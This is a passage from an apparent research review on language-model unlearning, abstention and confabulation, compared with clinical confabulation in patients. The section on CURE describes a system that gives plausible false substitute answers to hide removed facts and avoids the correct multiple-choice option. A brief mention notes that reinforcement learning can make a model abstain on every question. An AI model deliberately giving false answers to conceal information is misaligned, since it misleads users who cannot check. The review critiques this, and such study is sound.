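Moon's results count against the idea that stating a threshold is enough, but they don't refute the claim about incentives. If models have learned under grading that never rewards abstention, they had little reason to learn to follow a threshold. An external program could also apply the threshold for them. Moon tried this using the models' evaluations of their own answers, rescaled to match their actual accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, the program clearly beat letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line.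 But when Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of questions and applied it to another, the program did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75.

### What training does to abstention

Training a model on facts that are new to it can make it more or less willing to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on new information at first reduced false answers but later increased them. The increase may occur because each example trains the model to state something its existing knowledge doesn't support. This may be another reason models trained on TOFU's invented authors make up answers even when no knowledge has been removed.

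In refusal-aware tuning, researchers typically ask a model many questions, find the ones it gets wrong and train it to admit uncertainty on those. According to Moon, several research groups have used fine-tuning to teach models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. The training examples connect "I don't know" with an actual lack of knowledge. Some removal methods instead train a model to say "I don't know" about facts it still has, which doesn't teach that connection.

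Preference training, which rewards the replies that people or other models prefer, may make models overconfident. In Moon's comparison, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference training. The comparison covers only four related training recipes, so the result may not apply to all models. Overconfidence of this size would matter near the threshold for answering. For example, a model that answers only when its confidence is at least 75% would answer at 79% confidence, although it should abstain if it is right only 70% of the time.

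Other evidence suggests that the damage is partly superficial. Moon cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. If that adjustment is enough, the model still has useful information about which of its answers are likely to be right.

A reward can also encourage accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues train a model to state its confidence $q$ along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

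$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Suppose "London" has a 20% chance of being right. Stating 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.45. The reward also rises with $p$, so the model still benefits from finding the best answer. But the reward doesn't train the model to abstain, because "London, 20% sure" is still an answer. The user or another program has to decide whether 20% is enough.

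Attempts to train models to decide when to answer have had mixed results. Moon cites one project in which reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left a model's decisions insensitive to that threshold. In another, training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to handle them all. Reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can also make a model abstain on every question.

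Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds. After training at two thresholds, the model didn't consistently follow others, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Training at four thresholds made it answer less as the threshold rose, but its choices still differed too much from the rule it was supposed to learn. These results suggest that changing the grading would help only if training also covered a wide range of thresholds and prompts.

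Training models to reason through problems can also reduce abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested models on questions that they should not answer directly, such as those with false premises or unknown answers. Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. This fits the argument about grading, since such training usually rewards a correct final answer but not saying "I don't know". However, the models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

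### Low criterion or false confidence after unlearning

None of this research on thresholds and training tested unlearned models. It does suggest why unlearned models might confabulate, and how researchers could find out. Koriat and Goldsmith's model allows for three faults, each of which would have a different effect on the relationship between a model's confidence and its decision to answer:

| Fault after removal | What researchers would observe | Would a higher criterion help? |
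|---|---|---|
| The criterion falls | The model answers at levels of confidence where it used to abstain | Yes |
| Confidence becomes misleading | The model still abstains when its confidence is low, but it has high confidence in false answers | Very little |
| The decision ignores confidence | The model abstains about equally often at every level of confidence | Only if an external program applies it |

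Researchers could adapt the students' test to tell these faults apart. They would first make a model answer every question and measure its confidence in each answer, then ask the same questions again and let it abstain. Doing this before and after removal, with questions about removed, retained and invented subjects, would show whether removal changed the model's criterion for answering or its confidence. The test works only if the original model already abstains when its confidence is low.

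The wording of the prompt would have to stay the same throughout. After most removal methods, Zephyr rarely declined to answer, even when the prompt told it to if unsure, but Moon's "I abstain" line is much more restrictive. If that line raised abstention in an unlearned model as much as it did in Moon's models, a benchmark could show a large improvement in honesty that came entirely from the line. Questions about retained subjects would reveal this, because the model would also start to abstain on questions it could still answer correctly.

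## Methods for making models admit that a fact is gone

The most direct way to make a model abstain about removed material is to train it on "I don't know" replies. Used alone, this leaves most of the knowledge in place. Llama 3's score on hazardous biology, for example, was almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues therefore also tried it on a Zephyr model that had already lost the biology to RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations. The share of questions the model declined rose from 1.36% to 63.41%. But when they asked whether it was sure it didn't know, it declined again on only about two in five of those questions, so the share fell to 26.17% after two rounds.

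Gu and colleagues found that this training often fails when a question is reworded, and they conclude that it creates a shallow link between certain wordings and the phrase "I don't know". Some of the stock replies were refusals on grounds of harm, which may also explain part of the drop. A model that declines for that reason hasn't claimed ignorance, so it could answer "no" without contradicting itself when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know. Separate figures for the two kinds of reply would show how much of the drop these refusals explain.

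### Steering a model towards refusal

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), trains the model's activations rather than its output text. It takes a model already treated with RMU and pushes its activations for forget-set text towards a vector recorded when the model was about to output an admission of ignorance.

To get this vector, the researchers used the 20 unanswerable questions that the RMU model had declined. They recorded the activations in every layer at the last token before the reply and averaged them over the 20 questions. They then trained the model with the loss

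$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_t\left\lVert M_\theta^{(\ell)}(t;x)-c\,r\right\rVert^2\right]$$

This is RMU's loss with the averaged vector $r$ in place of the random vector $u$. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text protects general abilities. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 layers worked best. Training took about six minutes, while training on "I don't know" replies took three and a half hours.

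The last column below gives the share of its own answers to common-sense questions that each model called reasonable.

| Model | Declined | After two rounds | Rejections upheld | Approved its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% | 83.00% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% | 91.00% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% | 95.40% |

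Models treated with ReVa declined about as often as those with trained replies, but their rejections were much more stable, especially when ReVa followed BLUR, the variant of RMU. The model treated with RMU and ReVa still answered general-knowledge questions, getting 1,592 right, compared with 1,591 for the original.

### Self-knowledge or a learned habit

A stable refusal shows self-knowledge only if it depends on whether the model has the answer. A model could also keep refusing because it has learned to decline any question that sounds like hazardous biology.

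The follow-up question doesn't distinguish between these, because "yes" counts as upholding the rejection. In the table, the models that upheld more rejections also said "yes" more often about their common-sense answers. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but some of ReVa's stability could come from a greater tendency to say "yes". Asking "Do you in fact know the answer?" would help, because a consistent model would have to say "no".

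A longer test avoids this problem. Gu and colleagues asked a ReVa model paraphrased follow-up questions for five rounds, and its rejection rate fell by about a fifth each time, from 63.98% to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and finally 25.49%. The paper doesn't report whether the new answers were correct, so it is unclear whether persistent questioning recovered hazardous knowledge or produced confabulations.

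Results on multiple-choice questions are a stronger reason to doubt that ReVa creates self-knowledge. When "I don't know" was a fifth option, the model treated with RMU and ReVa chose it 7.18% of the time according to one of the paper's tables and 3.18% according to another, both well below the 20% expected from random choice. Yet the model scored only 30.56% on the ordinary four-option questions, so it must have been guessing on most of them. It declined most questions when it had to write an answer, but those refusals did not carry over to multiple choice. The format itself may discourage abstention, since the original model also rarely chose "I don't know".

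The vector may also contain more than a sense of missing knowledge. The researchers averaged the activations without subtracting those for answerable questions, so it could include the effect of the long instruction that came with all 20 questions, or anything else that is usually present just before a reply.

When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original model, without RMU first, it declined only 1.69% to 2.67% of questions. ReVa may produce refusals only where the facts are gone, which would favour self-knowledge. But the original model's accuracy also hardly changed, so the training may have been too weak to affect a model that RMU had not already disrupted.

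A better test would use biology questions that the ReVa model can still answer. If it declines those as often as the ones it can't answer, it has learned to avoid the topic. Declining mainly the ones it can't answer would show that its refusals depend on what it knows.

### Taking attention away from the facts

Attention shifting, the method of Tan and colleagues, tries to stop a model from using the words that carry a fact. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a sentence about Jaime Vasquez's father, tokens such as "Vasquez", "father" and "chef" normally receive a lot of it. The method chooses important tokens, mostly nouns and verbs, and calculates a new target for the attention $a_{ij}$ that token $i$ pays to token $j$:

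$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for an important token and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to suppress important tokens. The denominator makes the weights add up to one again, so attention taken from "chef" goes to words such as "the" and "was".

Training combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AS}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

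The first loss measures how far the model's attention on forget-set text is from the suppressed target. The second does the same for retain-set text, but with a target that slightly raises attention to important words. Both use KL divergence, summed over all layers and attention heads, and neither specifies what the model should output.

GPT-4's verdict that attention shifting produced no made-up answers holds for the original questions and for Tan and colleagues' chosen settings. The rate of fabrication was 7% for rephrased questions, 5% for slightly altered ones and 7% for questions with added noise. It also depended heavily on $\lambda$. The middle column below is a made-up example in which important tokens start with 80% of the attention:

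| $\lambda$ | Attention left on important tokens | Fabricated replies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 0% |

Because the weights must sum to one, even $\lambda=0.8$ leaves important tokens with almost half the attention in this example. The model can still use some of its stored information about the author, which may be enough to produce a plausible false answer. Fabrication stopped only when suppression was nearly complete.

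A model can avoid fabricating an answer without admitting that it doesn't know. When asked about Evelyn Desmet's birthplace, the model replied "Nobody knows", which is a claim about the world, not about the model itself as "I don't know" would have been. It replied "blank." when asked which genre Desmet writes in, and "nobody." when asked about the themes of another author's biographies.

The other methods in the same experiment also tended to produce the word "nobody". After NPO, the model wrote that nobody knew the secrets better than Vasquez, and after gradient ascent it repeated "nobody" eleven times in one reply. "Nobody knows" may therefore be a fragment of the same degraded output that happens to sound like an answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the knowledge in the model.

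### A broader answer that is still true

A model that is no longer allowed to say "dog" could say "animal" instead. The user would still get some true information, and the model would not have to abstain or invent a substitute. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained image-describing models to respond this way in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*.

Their method changes only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into activations for the language model. In the first stage, they train it on false captions, for example by showing a dog with a caption about a rabbit. In the second, the model writes several descriptions of each image, and reinforcement learning favours those with higher rewards. For a description $y$ of a forget-set image, the reward is essentially

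$$R(y)=-\lambda_1 N_{\text{forbidden}}(y)+\lambda_2 B(y)$$

$N_{\text{forbidden}}$ counts forbidden words and their synonyms, and $B$ is 1 if the description includes a correct broader term and 0 otherwise.

After the first stage alone, in which training supplies a false substitute, 29% of the model's replies on a set of pictures of objects and animals had nothing to do with the image, as did 86.67% on a set of faces. After both stages, the rates were 0.25% and 1.34%. Jia and colleagues counted only completely irrelevant replies, so a reply that mistook a dog for a wolf might not have counted.

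The second stage also worked on its own, producing no irrelevant replies on either set. But on the faces, the model trained this way still recognised the forgotten person about half the time when asked directly whether the image showed them, compared with less than 4% of the time after both stages. The false captions therefore helped remove the ability to recognise a person, and the reward for broader terms repaired the damage the captions did to the replies.

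Giving a broader answer would be harder for text-only models. An image model can detect the animal's four legs and fur in the picture, whereas a text model that gives Desmet's birthplace as "Europe" needs some other source for that information. If the source is knowledge the model has retained, the removal was incomplete, and the broader answer may reveal more than the person who requested the removal would accept.

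### Clean removal still leaves the question of what to say

Some researchers plan for removal before training starts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model that stores what it learns from each source in neurons that can be switched off. Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 of the pool are active when the model trains on that article.

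Facts that appear in many articles tend to end up in the shared neurons, because each of those articles reinforces them there. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from the other articles interfere with learning it in the shared neurons. The article's own 100 neurons face much less interference, so they learn the fact first and leave the shared neurons little to learn.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They tested removal by activating the most similar other article's neurons instead of the target's. Recall of facts unique to the target fell sharply, while facts shared with other articles survived, much as in a model retrained without the target. In a second model, they switched off the neurons for the seven Harry Potter books. When they then trained it on part of the books, it relearned the rest no faster than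 a model that had never seen the books learned it. By contrast, ten training steps were enough to reverse unlearning by NPO.

Switching neurons off doesn't erase anything, though, so anyone who has the weights and the article's title could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues note that setting the neurons' weights to zero would make the removal permanent, but articles share these neurons. With 6 million articles and 100 neurons each, every neuron in the pool is used by about 75,000 articles. A single deletion would remove only about one of another article's 100 neurons on average, but thousands of deletions could do substantial damage.

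After the clean removal, the model still produced fluent text, as expected of any model that predicts text. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, about the Dursleys of Privet Drive, it continued with a report of a meeting at which a city council approved an offer. This differs slightly from confabulating in reply to a question, because the prompt was a passage to continue and the model had no chat training.

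The same applies to filtering, which removes unwanted material from the data before training. A filtered model is a retain-only model for whatever the filter caught. Never having seen a fact doesn't teach a model to abstain, as the retain-only models showed when they invented professions for an unknown author's father. Both approaches solve erasure but leave abstention to later training. Ghosal and colleagues say it is still an open question how to train such a model further without mixing its sources again.

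An external check could help if it could detect from the activations that the facts were missing. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, used unlearning to create examples for such a check. They wanted to train probes to estimate the chance that a model's answer is correct, but a capable model makes too few errors on easy questions to provide many examples of wrong answers. They applied gentle gradient ascent to 11,679 easy science questions, trained a probe on the weakened model, and then used it on the original model's answers to much harder questions.

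Probes trained on unlearned models had better Brier scores than ordinary probes in 10 of 12 comparisons. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimated chance that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. For Llama 3.1's answers to GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the score fell from 0.494 to 0.320.

Most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. The probes became better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. Llama answered 24.7% of the GPQA questions correctly, so a probe that gave 24.7% for every answer would have scored 0.186, better than either trained probe. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, reporting the model's true accuracy for every answer would have beaten the probe trained on the unlearned model. Nobody would know that accuracy in advance, but the results are still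 weak evidence that unlearning leaves a usable sign of which answers are wrong.

Hager and colleagues also applied the probes to the original models, not the unlearned ones, and did not train any model to abstain. The probe's training questions included science questions, a subject the model had partly unlearned, and common-sense questions, which it had not unlearned. Researchers could adapt this setup by testing such a probe on the unlearned model, using subjects absent from the probe's training, and replacing low-confidence answers with "I don't know".

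### A treatment for confabulating patients

Clinicians similarly want patients to stop reporting false memories without doubting the true ones. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a trial of 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. All had confabulated for at least three months without improving, and half had had a stroke in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery. Some believed the hospital was an art exhibition, and all acted on false beliefs, for example by trying to leave for work.

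Ten patients received nine sessions over three weeks. In each session they learned 12 new items, tried to recall them immediately and again after a delay, and then heard which of their answers were right. The other ten waited three weeks before starting the treatment, and five of them left hospital too early to complete it.

The treated patients confabulated significantly less and gave significantly more correct answers. The waiting patients didn't improve until they received the treatment themselves. Relatives reported that the benefits extended to everyday life. The improvement lasted, based on later assessments of five treated patients 3, 9 or 18 months after the treatment ended.

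The waiting group makes spontaneous recovery an unlikely explanation, but the researchers didn't assign patients at random. They assigned them first in order of arrival and later by where they lived, so that everyone could complete the treatment. The waiting patients received no alternative sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of feedback from that of memory practice or attention from a therapist. The evidence about everyday life comes from relatives, who knew the patient was having treatment and may have expected it to help.

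Two earlier case studies suggest that feedback affects confabulation. In one, a patient was rewarded for pressing a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing. After 51 sessions he was also confabulating less, although the training had targeted only his swearing. In the other, therapists spent 76 sessions comparing a patient's recorded confabulations with reality. The trial's researchers think that consistent feedback was the common factor, and warn that inconsistent feedback seems to reinforce confabulation.

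The gains in the trial generalized more broadly than those from most "I don't know" training. Patients worked with different material in every session, and their relatives noticed changes in conversations that had not been rehearsed in therapy. Models trained on "I don't know" replies can fail even on the forget set, and the refusal rate on one of TOFU's forget sets was only 12.5%.

This may be because the two procedures teach different things. The patients gave their own answers and learned which were right, so they could connect the feeling of a false memory with being wrong. They also gave more correct answers, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to answer. In "I don't know" training, the model never attempts an answer. Every question about a removed subject is paired with the same kind of reply, so the model can learn when to give it by recognising the subject. Refusal-aware tuning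 is closer to the patients' treatment because it starts from the model's own wrong answers.

Researchers could test this with TOFU by removing knowledge of 20 authors and then training the model to abstain on only ten of them. If the model had learned a list of names, it would abstain on those ten and confabulate about the other ten. If it had learned to detect missing knowledge, it would abstain on all 20, and on newly invented authors, while still answering questions about the 180 it was meant to keep.

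### Abstaining or giving a substitute

Not everyone agrees that an unlearned model should abstain. A plausible false answer might hide a removal that an unusual "I don't know" could reveal.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* takes the second approach with a system called CURE. The original model writes a draft, and the system searches a list of removed facts for any that resemble it. A small add-on then checks whether the draft leaks one of them and, if so, rewrites the draft. The paper scores replies partly by plausibility, the probability a retain-only model assigns to the reply. On indirect questions about TOFU authors, CURE reduced leaks by 69.2%, compared with 6.7% for RMU.

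However, substitute answers can reveal that a fact was removed. The paper's running example is the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. In the substitute answers, he is a renowned artist when the question names her, but a chef when it describes her only as a Taiwanese author of leadership books. Anyone who asks both questions can tell that at least one answer is false.

Multiple-choice answers reveal even more. On WMDP's biology questions, the CURE model chose one of the offered options 97.41% of the time, but the right one only 0.08% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the model was avoiding the correct option. A person who knew this could cross out the model's choice and raise their chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. CURE also has to keep its list of removed facts, which is awkward if someone asked for their details to be deleted.

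A simple calculation shows how much an abstention reveals. If a model always abstains about removed people, and does so about people it never knew with probability $a$, one abstention multiplies the odds that a removal took place by

$$\frac{P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{never known})}=\frac{1}{a}$$

Gemma-4-12B consistently declined to describe two thirds of the obscure athletes in the Bielik experiment, so the odds would rise by a factor of at most about 1.5 for a similar model. The factor would be in the hundreds for the Bielik models, which almost never declined.

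Abstaining about every unknown person doesn't hide the removal of a famous subject, because users expect any model to know about Harry Potter. Giving a false answer doesn't hide it either, since users will recognise that the plot is wrong. A false answer hides a removal only from people who can't check it, who are also the most likely to believe it.

Substitutes are therefore easiest to justify when the content matters little and the removal must stay secret. In most other cases, a model could give the same reply, such as "I don't have reliable information about this person", when asked about people whose details were removed and people it never learned about. The reply would be true of both groups if the removal had worked.

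## How far patients and language models can be compared

Much of the clinical research behind these predictions is about patients who are wrong about their own lives, but the facts researchers remove from models are about other people or subjects such as biology. If confabulation is a disorder of personal memory, studies of patients may reveal little about a model that gets an author's birthplace wrong.

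### Personal memories and general knowledge

The patient TA clearly shows this difference. TA developed a lasting memory disorder after an aneurysm ruptured in the right internal carotid artery, which supplies much of the front of the brain. TA confabulated when La Corte and colleagues asked about personal memories, the current date and place, and plans for the future, but not when they asked general-knowledge questions, even about the future of the wider world. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* gives the example of asking what medical breakthrough is likely in the next ten years. According to the same paper, people with amnesia usually keep most of their impersonal knowledge, whether or not they confabulate.

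However, TA had normal access to general knowledge, so the test could hardly show how TA would respond to a gap in it. Because an unlearned model has such a gap, patients who get general-knowledge questions wrong are more relevant.

One of them is AB, a woman with Korsakoff syndrome. Kopelman and colleagues (1997), in *Confabulation Extending Across Episodic, Personal, and General Semantic Memory*, found that she confabulated about events in her life, facts about herself and general knowledge. Her case is unusual because about a month after she entered hospital her doctors also found advanced cervical cancer. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, writes that doctors would now suspect an autoimmune complication of the cancer, which could have affected her brain more widely than Korsakoff syndrome does.

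Kopelman gave the same test, the Confabulation Battery, to a 61-year-old man called C, who had Korsakoff syndrome without cancer. C confabulated heavily about his own life but not unusually often about general knowledge. His general knowledge errors included saying that Marilyn Monroe and the Pope had both been assassinated. The line between personal and general knowledge isn't always sharp, however. C was in hospital in the early 2000s, but he named Richard Nixon as the American president. That question is about public facts, but the answer depends on what year the patient thinks it is, and C thought it was 1976.

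Both patients also gave more false answers than expected to questions about their own past that nobody could be expected to answer. This counts against the view that confabulating patients generally say they don't know when asked such questions, though two cases are too few to show how common the exception is.

A test of general knowledge alone provides more direct evidence. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) used statements such as "Two animals of each kind were brought onto the Ark by Moses". Many healthy people accept this, although they know that it was Noah. Patients, whether or not they confabulated, had more trouble than healthy people rejecting substitutes related to the right answer. Only the confabulating patients were also unusually likely to accept unrelated substitutes. So their checking can fail on impersonal facts too, at least when they judge a statement someone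 else supplied.

The objection is therefore serious for Schnider's reality filtering and Dalla Barba's temporal consciousness, because both theories concern a person's place in time. It matters much less for the research on the feeling of knowing and the response criterion, which relied largely on general-knowledge questions, although many of the participants in that research were healthy.

### A disease that destroys general knowledge

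Semantic dementia looks like a closer match for unlearning. In this disease, the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away, and patients gradually lose general knowledge, including the meanings of words. Their memory for recent events in their own lives is much better preserved. A patient shown a picture of an eagle may give no name, a broader term such as "bird", or a related word such as "duck".

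These errors can change as the disease advances. *Charting the Progression in Semantic Dementia* (Hodges, Graham and Patterson, 1995) followed a patient, J.L., who first called an eagle a duck, then a bird, and after about 18 months a horse. "Horse" resembles a model's "London" because both are very familiar answers of roughly the right type.

Rogers and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, reproduced the main kinds of error in a small neural network. They trained it to link the appearance of objects with their names and descriptions through a shared layer of units, then removed a growing share of that layer's connections at random. Similar objects have similar patterns of activity in the shared layer, so mild damage can make the pattern for an eagle closer to a duck's. Heavier damage leaves only what most birds have in common, so the network can still produce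 "bird" but not "eagle". Eventually no name becomes active enough to count as an answer.

For unlearning, this suggests that partial removal should produce related answers, such as another Belgian city when asked for Evelyn Desmet's birthplace. Deeper removal should produce broader answers, such as "Belgium", and the deepest removal should produce no answer.

The last step probably doesn't carry over, because of how the two kinds of network choose a word. In the small network, each name has its own unit, whose activity depends only on its own input $z_i$:

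$$a_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

A language model's softmax makes the options compete for a fixed total. In this made-up example, damage has left only weak support for three names:

| Name | Input | Activity of a separate unit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | −1 | 27% | 67% |
| Swan | −2 | 12% | 24% |
| Horse | −3 | 5% | 9% |

If a unit has to reach 50% to count, the small network gives no answer, while the language model outputs "duck" with apparent confidence. After deep removal, a model should therefore abstain only if it had already learned to. Otherwise it should give a very common answer or produce gibberish.

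The few relevant examples don't settle this. When Ji and colleagues removed facts about Isaac Newton, the model went from true answers to apologies to nonsense, but three checkpoints are too few to show whether related or broader answers came in between. One reply about Desmet kept the broader fact that she is Belgian, although much of the rest was garbled. To test this properly, researchers would need to save copies of a model throughout the removal and sort each copy's answers into correct, related, broader, unrelated, absent and garbled.

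Language models can be compared to patients with semantic dementia only when removal erases the knowledge. A patient who can't name an eagle usually also struggles to match the word to a picture or to draw the bird from memory, which suggests that the knowledge itself is lost. Llama 3 kept nearly all its knowledge after training on "I don't know" replies, so the comparison doesn't apply there.

### Other differences and what they weaken

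Patients' daily lives can contradict their false memories. C said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because the brother had emigrated, but the brother visited him every week. A model answering a single question can compare its answer only with the text of the conversation. This difference weakens predictions based on Schnider's patients, who acted on their false ideas.

A false answer is stronger evidence of damage in a person than in a language model. If someone who used to say "I don't know" starts to invent answers after a stroke, the stroke has probably impaired something. A model may invent answers after knowledge removal because its training taught it to answer even when it doesn't know, rather than because the removal broke a checking process.

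An experiment on ordinary models suggests that the instructions in a prompt strongly affect whether they express doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, using many wordings and three instructions that asked only for an answer. On 36% of the questions they initially got wrong, the models never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. Adding a fourth instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, reduced that share to 4%. But a single expression of doubt under any wording removed a question from this group, so the models may still have answered confidently most of the time.

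Another difference is that a stroke destroys whatever tissue depends on the blocked or burst artery, while in unlearning an optimizer changes the weights that most readily lower the loss. Neuropsychologists often infer that two abilities are separate because some patients lose one and keep the other. The same pattern in an unlearned model is weaker evidence, because unlearning itself may have created the separation. Severity is also harder to compare, since a small, well-placed change to the weights could block an answer that much larger random damage would leave intact. Researchers could measure the effect of selecting which weights to change by deleting random weights from a copy of the original model until it had forgotten as much as the unlearned one, then comparing the two models' false answers.

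Finally, there is no agreed way to measure what a model believes. *Stranger than Fiction* treats a patient's false statements as sincere reports of belief, and patients show their conviction when they try to leave hospital for work. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* suggests that a model lacks a stable "semantic belief" if it gives incompatible answers to the same question. That is reasonable, but consistent answers don't show that a model has such a belief. It could repeat "London" simply because the word is common in such sentences.

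This weakens predictions that rely on patients' conviction or insight, including those drawn from the treatment trial. Research on confidence is easier to apply, as long as the measure of confidence predicts what the model does, as it did for Gemma 27B.

### Competing meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers also disagree about what to call a model's false answers. "Hallucination" is the usual word, but its meaning varies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* examined 91 papers with that word in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident error, 40% as any factual error and 21% as a departure from a source text. The rest used it for answers that contradict themselves.

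*Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". The term doesn't imply that a model perceives anything, it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and it also describes ordinary memory slips in healthy people. The paper itself defines confabulation as an impulse to fill gaps with a coherent story.

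Their evidence for this impulse in models is thin. They scored replies from 0 to 1 on how much they resembled stories. In one collection, false replies averaged 0.62 and true ones 0.52, but people wrote those replies, not models. In another, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the averages were only 0.66 and 0.64. In a third, the gap was about 0.10, but the published averages don't separate replies written by people from those written by models.

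Two other definitions are more precise, but they conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. They exclude consistent errors because those have other causes, such as false statements in the training data.

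*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026, uses "hallucination" only for errors that a model makes, without expressing doubt, under every wording, instruction and decoding setting that the researchers try. If any of these produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion", a name taken from the question about Moses. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

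Suppose a model first says that Desmet was born in London, and researchers then repeat the question in many ways. The model never expresses doubt:

| Later answers | Farquhar and colleagues | *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes London, sometimes Brussels | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always London | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong city each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |

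If confabulation means any fluent falsehood given as fact, "London" is a confabulation in every row. The narrower definitions could rank removal methods in opposite orders. For example, heavy gradient ascent might make a model repeat one false answer, while a gentler method might leave it varying between true and false ones. The first method would then produce more confabulation under one definition, and the second would produce more under the other.

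In the October 2026 experiments, persistent errors were also harder for uncertainty-based detectors to catch. The detectors missed about half of the persistent errors that remained after the models had been allowed to say "I don't know", compared with 36% of the errors that some change could correct.

Neither definition fits patients well. Patients in the study that retested them after a year confabulated again on about 45% of the questions they had confabulated on before, so their confabulations were neither arbitrary nor fully persistent. Many of their false answers were misplaced true memories, so the knowledge was not simply missing. Researchers have also used the Moses test, which gave "semantic illusion" its name, to study confabulating patients.

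The persistence test could help show whether unlearning only suppressed a fact, but a model may also answer a new wording correctly by luck. If a model with no knowledge of Desmet's birthplace had a 5% chance of guessing Brussels each time, and the guesses were independent, it would have a 79% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 30 attempts. Comparing the unlearned model with a retain-only model would show how often guessing succeeds.

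*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the philosophy of memory, argues that confabulations shouldn't be defined as false, even in people, because the same faulty process can produce a true memory. By that reasoning, a model's lucky guess of "Brussels" could be a confabulation. Classifying answers by their cause is sensible, but it requires knowing how the model arrived at them.

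There is also a case against using clinical terms for machines at all. Sui and colleagues call both "hallucination" and "confabulation" anthropomorphic, and mention a debate in medicine over whether the stigma of "hallucination" is worse than the misleading associations of "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues accept that such metaphors should be used with care.

The objection is partly right, because "confabulation" suggests a damaged memory and a sincere speaker. A retain-only model has lost nothing, and it produces false answers by the same process as true ones. Calling the false answers a symptom could lead developers to look for a fault when the model is doing what it was trained to do. "Fabrication", which about 40% of researchers in one survey preferred, is also misleading because it suggests that the model makes things up on purpose.

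Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting whether the answer was false, whether it changed when they repeated or reworded the question, and whether it included any expression of doubt. None of these observations depends on a theory of memory or belief.
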